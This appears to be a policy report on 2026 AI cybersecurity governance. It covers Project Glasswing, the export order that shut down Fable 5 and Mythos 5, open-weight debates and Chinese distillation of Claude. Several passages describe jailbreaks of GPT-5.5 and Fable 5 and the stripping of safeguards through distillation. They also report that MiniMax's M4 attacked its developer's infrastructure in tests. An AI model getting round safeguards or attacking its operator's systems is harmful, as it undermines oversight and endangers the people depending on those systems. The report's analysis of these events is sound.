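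These points establish that publication removes controls, but supporters of restrictions also need to show that restrictions would prevent serious harm. The House chairs cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of misuse than NTIA had, but it does not settle how much the model added to the attacker's other tools. An American limit on publication also would not have applied to DeepSeek.

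Some people who worry about open weights don't want a ban. Anthony Barrett, a commenter whom NTIA quotes, proposed a staged release much like the one Thinking Machines now recommends.

### Reasons to leave them open

Many researchers need access to model weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, told NTIA that open weights let far more people study safety than the few employed at large companies. Many of the experiments on refusals and data filtering depended on access to weights, but they mostly used small or medium-sized models. A restriction on only the most dangerous models would therefore leave much of this research unaffected, but would hinder research on how the largest models behave more.

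Privacy is a reason for hospitals and banks in particular to use open models. They can run one on their own computers and keep patients' or customers' data away from any AI company. The provider of a closed model can promise not to store the data, but the hospital or bank has to trust that promise.

Open models also put pressure on prices. Alibaba charges overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs four times as much for input and more than six times as much for output, though it is a stronger model. Alibaba could undercut Anthropic without publishing weights, but publishing them also lets other companies host the same model and undercut Alibaba.

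Gomes is most concerned about the concentration of power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that cloud companies rent out, and 30 of these offer the chips that advanced AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a frontier model, but they can adapt a published one to their own languages and laws. This benefits them, although the models that run on ordinary servers are much smaller than the best open ones. Gomes proposes to govern the chips instead, with hardware that verifies what it is running, but acknowledges the problem that older chips lack such hardware.

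The best argument against an American restriction may be that other countries also publish model weights. NTIA warned that the risks would persist if other capable countries didn't adopt similar limits. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the world towards Chinese models. Chinese models already accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

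This argument was weaker when NTIA published its report. The leading open-weight model was then Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, so an American restriction might have delayed worldwide access to weights of that quality. In 2026, Chinese models were in the lead, so the same restriction would have stopped releases such as Inkling while the most capable open-weight models remained available to download.

A restriction might also fail in court. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Abundance Institute and Mozilla told NTIA that the constitution's protection of free speech may cover publishing weights. But the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that it provides no general right to distribute them.

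### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

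The chairs found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. They compare this with the spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress issued a warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The chairs argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

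The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't have to send data to the developer or depend on it for repairs, and the chairs themselves say that replacing a model can take months rather than years. Their worry about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because ordinary tests may not reveal how a model acts in unusual situations.

The chairs also cite GLM-5.3 as evidence that Chinese models no longer remain safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The lag on Epoch AI's cyber index was still about six months, so the weaker part of the old assumption is that a lag of that length is safe.

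The chairs make 12 recommendations, including that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also call for systematic testing, a list of the AI components in each product, and an American programme to build open-weight models.

Banning Americans from using a model doesn't stop it from spreading. A contractor would have to remove GLM-5.3 from its systems, but a criminal in any country could still download it. The ban addresses dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws, but has almost no effect on misuse by outsiders. It might slow Chinese developers' later models a little by reducing their income from licences and hosted services. The proposed American programme would increase the spread of AI capabilities by putting more capable weights into public hands.

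### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

An American restriction would matter more if Chinese developers also held back their weights. Some have, including Alibaba, which launched its flagship Qwen3-Max as a closed model in September 2025. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that the Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access.

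Chinese companies moved further toward openness in the following weeks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and a week later Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the successor to its closed flagship. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi Jinping had endorsed both open source and "security and controllability" in the same July speech, and concluded that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance them.

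Developers have also attached more conditions to their weights. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, says that large-scale users of Kimi K3 need a commercial licence. This requirement limits how companies can profit from the model, but criminals are unlikely to comply with it.

The clearest sign of safety-related restraint dates from December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) named MiniMax and DeepSeek among the companies adopting staged disclosure. MiniMax said it had restricted some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model and would offer them only to approved Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken published encryption schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure. DeepSeek had just set stricter safety requirements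 for releasing its most advanced models. The article appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, which has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible. The companies may also still publish the full weights, in which case their policy will have lengthened the lag by however long they waited.

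## Limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

MiniMax's plan to reserve some of M4's abilities for approved institutions resembles what Anthropic did eight months earlier. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at hacking, and offered it only to organisations it approved. In June, the US government restricted the next two models in the family, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so tightly that Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Both restrictions limited only who could use the models, because Anthropic never published the weights of any of them.

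### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for approved organisations Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme aimed to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before models with similar capabilities reached people who would misuse them. Anthropic also said it still had to develop safeguards strong enough for a public release.

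The programme began with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The benefits could spread well beyond these organisations, since anyone who installs an update from Apple or Microsoft gets the fixes it contains.

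Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, thought Anthropic's caution was justified, while pointing out that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. Willison checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and found a March 2026 repair to code of that age in the project's public records. Willison also quoted the results of Anthropic's test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

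On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need tools of this kind, far more than the programme's roughly 200 members.

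Even a list of 200 was hard to control. In April, outsiders reached the restricted model using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications firm soon after the government asked it to, but the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic's vetting.

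### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

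Cloudflare and Mozilla were repairing their own code. Progress was much slower in open-source software generally, where maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, and security firms then checked some of the results by hand.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
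| Reviewers checked it | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

(The 530 include up to 175 that only the model had rated, because some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for the checks.)

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic might have missed unannounced repairs, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

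By November, the 90-day window was a weaker excuse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Some of the reports were also poor. Anthropic had marked about 1,650 as duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

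Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says the whole project led to 217 fixes. That must be too low, since Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws by May. The count evidently omits much of the work companies did on their own software, but it is still a poor result for the open-source projects that many of them depend on.

People to fix flaws were scarcer than models to find them. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a public model with much weaker hacking skills. They too were fixing their own code. A head start is therefore worth more to a company with security staff than to a volunteer project, which may still have unread reports when the head start ends. Anthropic later set up a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers, but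 Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the money comes as Claude credits. Credits can help produce more patches, but someone still has to review those patches.

### How long Mythos Preview kept its lead

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model with similar skills, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, well above GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. AISI's full set has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, so the 2.8-point gap between the top two can't amount to more than two or three tasks, and they are best treated as level.

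Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also close on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, as had every other model at the time. By late May, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview had completed both simulations. Mythos Preview also had the best results on two new tests of how well models build exploits, so it probably kept some lead on the hardest tasks.

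*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 among publicly available models, but ordinary customers got it with safeguards against hacking. OpenAI also ran a trusted-access programme that gave approved defenders more of its models' hacking capabilities (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). AISI's scores therefore don't necessarily reflect what a member of the public could get from GPT-5.5.

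OpenAI's safeguards were unreliable. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass safeguards for a whole class of forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

Mythos Preview was the only model of its class for a few weeks at most. After that, Anthropic's restriction could prevent misuse only as long as attackers found GPT-5.5's safeguards harder to get past than Anthropic's vetting. In early June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, but AISI's tests indicated that OpenAI, its main competitor, already had one.

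The lead over open-weight models lasted longer. GLM-5.3 took about five months to match Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits without help. But that doesn't mean it is as good overall, and no published test seems to show that it is.

The lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index suggests that GLM-5.3 didn't match Mythos Preview in general hacking skill. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from 16 October, the date of the estimate, gives mid-March to mid-April, which would make the two models about equal. Epoch normally counts from a model's release, so January or February is more likely. If so, Mythos Preview's lead had lasted five months for the basic ability to build exploits and at least six months for general hacking skill.

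### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan, whose sources described the calls, add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every leading company's models. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

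At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but Anthropic did not. At 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

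The shutdown affected individual users and the many companies that had built Claude into their own software. Some of this software switched to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised these companies to find every program that might call the two models and to work out which foreign employees could reach the models through those programs.

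### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on social media that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a jailbreak that unlocks a cyberweapon is serious by definition.

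In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 despite knowing that someone could jailbreak it. The government had already threatened export controls over the telecommunications company's access to Mythos Preview, and Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

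Anthropic disputed most of this. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem, and Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter contained no details of the threat and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company said that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would stop every leading company from releasing new ones, since no company could make a model impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

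Anthropic's later tests support the claim that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. Under the marginal-risk test that NTIA used for open weights, the jailbreak added no risk.

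Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders shared its view. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Fable 5 gave the public a model with Mythos-level skills behind safeguards that Anthropic expected someone to defeat completely one day. That gave the government a better argument for its order than this particular jailbreak did, and a minor failure three days after launch was a reason to recheck the safeguards. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

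But the same reasoning applied to GPT-5.5, for which AISI had already found a universal jailbreak. An official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they were below the level Mythos had set. AISI's scores seem inconsistent with that claim, at least for Mythos Preview, though Mythos 5 was newer and may have been further ahead.

### Is using a model an export?

Export controls mostly apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the United States, but they also cover some disclosures within it. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's own country, known as a "deemed export".

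Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert cited by Dawn said the department had never used the 2018 power before.

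The rule on military intelligence was an odd basis for this order, because the rule concerns particular countries and the order also covered British and Canadian citizens. Answering a customer's question with a model is also probably not an export, because the customer never sees the weights or the source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

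Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against one reply the department might make, that access could count as a slow release of the technology because customers can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The essay argues that Fable's answers likewise shouldn't count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

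The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, by which a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's order named the models, not particular answers. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it.

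Export law fits the transfer of weights much better than it fits access to a model, because a company that sends a weights file abroad has handed over the model itself. President Biden's administration had planned to control such transfers through its AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025. Alongside limits on chips, the rule created a category of controlled exports for the weights of some advanced closed models. It exempted published weights. Export regulations make a similar exception for software that is already widely available, and there is little point in requiring a licence to send foreigners a file they can download.

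The diffusion rule concerned possession. A developer that kept its weights on its own servers could still have answered questions from abroad without exporting them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying that it stifled American innovation. (Harvard Law Review describes this as a rescission and Mayer Brown as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the department did not rely on its category for weights in June 2026.)

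Thirteen months later, the same administration went further than the rule it had dropped. It treated use of a model as an export and applied this to every foreign national. Neither measure restricted open weights, so a British company that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could still download Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that had reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report.

### The terms on which the models returned

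The government restored access to the more dangerous version, Mythos 5, first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to more than 100 American institutions without a licence. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Starting with Mythos 5 made some sense because the government could approve each institution by name, which was impossible for Fable 5's users.

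Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found Fable 5 worse at coding and unwilling to answer basic biology questions.

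Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any future model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first factor.

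The order soon affected other companies. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It opened access more widely in July. Trump's executive order of 2 June had made it voluntary for developers to share models before release. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they stayed out of that process. A company that might lose its best product in 90 minutes has a strong reason to take part. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

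There is little sign that the order slowed the spread of hacking skills. Anthropic already blocked users in China, and GPT-5.5 remained on sale. At most, the order gave foreign competitors 18 fewer days to collect Fable 5's answers for training their own models. It also interrupted the defensive work that Mythos 5 was meant to support, for two weeks at the approved American institutions and for longer elsewhere. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign members.

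### Who can use Mythos now

Anthropic still sells one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5.2 for everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Both cost the same, less than a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

Security teams apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program. Before October, it covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, and Project Glasswing was a separate scheme. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic then merged the two into a programme with three levels of access. Applicants choose the level that suits their work, and Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, teams can request advanced hacking abilities for Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The programme thus also loosens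 the safeguards on models that anyone can buy.

Researchers in biology have their own scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Liu, a blogger who applied to the cyber programme, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that individuals as well as organisations may be eligible.

Vetting gives Anthropic and OpenAI influence over the security industry, because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios calls them kingmakers for this reason. A small security firm that fails the vetting, or waits months for an answer, has to compete with rivals that already have Mythos.

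Some customers can get part of the benefit of Mythos through other products. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, so a company can have the model search its code for flaws and suggest repairs without using Mythos directly. This is close to the structured access that Shevlane proposed. But the same search also helps an attacker who runs it on somebody else's code, and open-source code is available to everyone.

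## Efforts to stop Chinese developers training on American models' outputs

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it vets everyone who wants access to Mythos. But a developer who collects enough answers from a public Claude model can train on them and gain some of its abilities without having its weights. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing this, and the US government accused six. American companies made their models harder to copy, and in November Reuters reported that this had helped delay a major Chinese model.

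### How distillation works

The developer chooses questions in an area where its own model, the student, is weak. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. A program can check whether generated code runs, and another model can score answers to open-ended questions. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the remaining questions and answers.

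In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, cites this project and a former Alibaba engineer, who explained that the method appeals to developers because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

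The last step works like the supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI sold to its customers, with the teacher's answers as the examples.

Epoch AI points out that "distillation" originally meant training a student model to copy the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher rates one word 60% likely, another 30% and another 10%, the student learns all three numbers. Someone who sees only the finished text gets one word, and would have to ask the same question many times to estimate the probabilities.

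Even so, training on a model's outputs takes much less text than pre-training. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on 800,000 answers from its R1 model, or about 4 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the text O'Brien and colleagues used to pre-train each of their small research models.

A developer can also use a teacher model without having the student copy its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, for use as rewards in reinforcement learning. A developer can also have the teacher write tens of thousands of new tasks for training the student.

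### What the student gains

DeepSeek's experiment with R1 gives some idea of how much ability a student model gains from training on another model's outputs. The students were Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The table uses the scores Epoch AI lists for AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (a graduate-level science test).

| Model | Weights active at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
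|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight student comes within five points of R1 on MATH but trails it by more than 20 on the other two tests. A developer who reports only the most favorable benchmark can therefore make a student look much closer to its teacher than it is.

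Small student models are especially weak at recalling facts. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on knowledge-heavy tests. The difference can be hard to notice in ordinary use, since people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons.

Epoch AI cites Lambert's argument that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer trying to catch up therefore still needs chips, training environments and people who know how to use them, even if it distills a stronger model.

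A model trained on another model's outputs mostly doesn't inherit that model's safeguards. The original model's filters run on its provider's servers, and its answers to ordinary questions contain few refusals for the new model to imitate. The new model's developer would have to add safeguards itself.

Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, in its own research, distillation helped models gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. This is plausible because better reasoning helps with nearly everything, but Anthropic gives no figures.

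### The accusations

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

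Anthropic published its own accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

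Anthropic's later counts were much higher.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
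| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap, so adding up the column would double-count. The June figure comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, an American think tank. SCSP's total of 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts covers only the February and June announcements. SCSP warns that these are the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

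The counts are a poor measure of how much training data the companies gained. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it already had. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. It did this nearly 300,000 times in one ten-day period, and it kept at least some of the conversations for training. The counts also leave out any exchanges Anthropic missed and conversations that developers bought second-hand. SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that resell access to Claude.

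The US government made its own accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that an official, Michael Kratsios, said copying could also strip out a model's guardrails. In September, a more detailed joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. It said they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

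Chinese companies almost certainly collected answers on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek, and Mahmood testified to the House committee that Google and xAI had made similar complaints. The agencies' support is some further evidence, although they may have relied partly on the companies' records. But nobody can tell from logs of requests how much training on the answers improved the models. The agencies also call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which is a much stronger claim than that the companies collected answers on a large scale.

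### Chinese replies and the legal position

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The two governments were about to hold talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), so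 both had reasons to take a firm line.

The ministry is right that American companies do this too. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, whereas Anthropic tries to stop Chinese developers from using its models. SCSP also treats permission as the key distinction.

Distillation itself is not illegal, as AsiaOne notes. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission. Breaking these terms is mainly a contract matter, and a contract is hard to enforce against a company in China that used other people's names. Anthropic says the resellers often use stolen credit cards or login details, which is a crime in most places, but a developer who buys from a reseller may not have committed it. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard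 industry practice begins, and no court seems to have settled that question for these cases.

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments. In May, Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had doubted that the American government's plans would worry Chinese developers much.

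Customers who thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model had their conversations, including live passwords and companies' internal documents, sent to Anthropic. Anthropic says this probably broke privacy laws and the developers' own terms of service.

### Distillation or engineering?

In an investigation published on 17 November, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies sell software that automates the process, and specialist workers prepare the training material. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training examples in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring them. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and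 Meituan, a food-delivery company, used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

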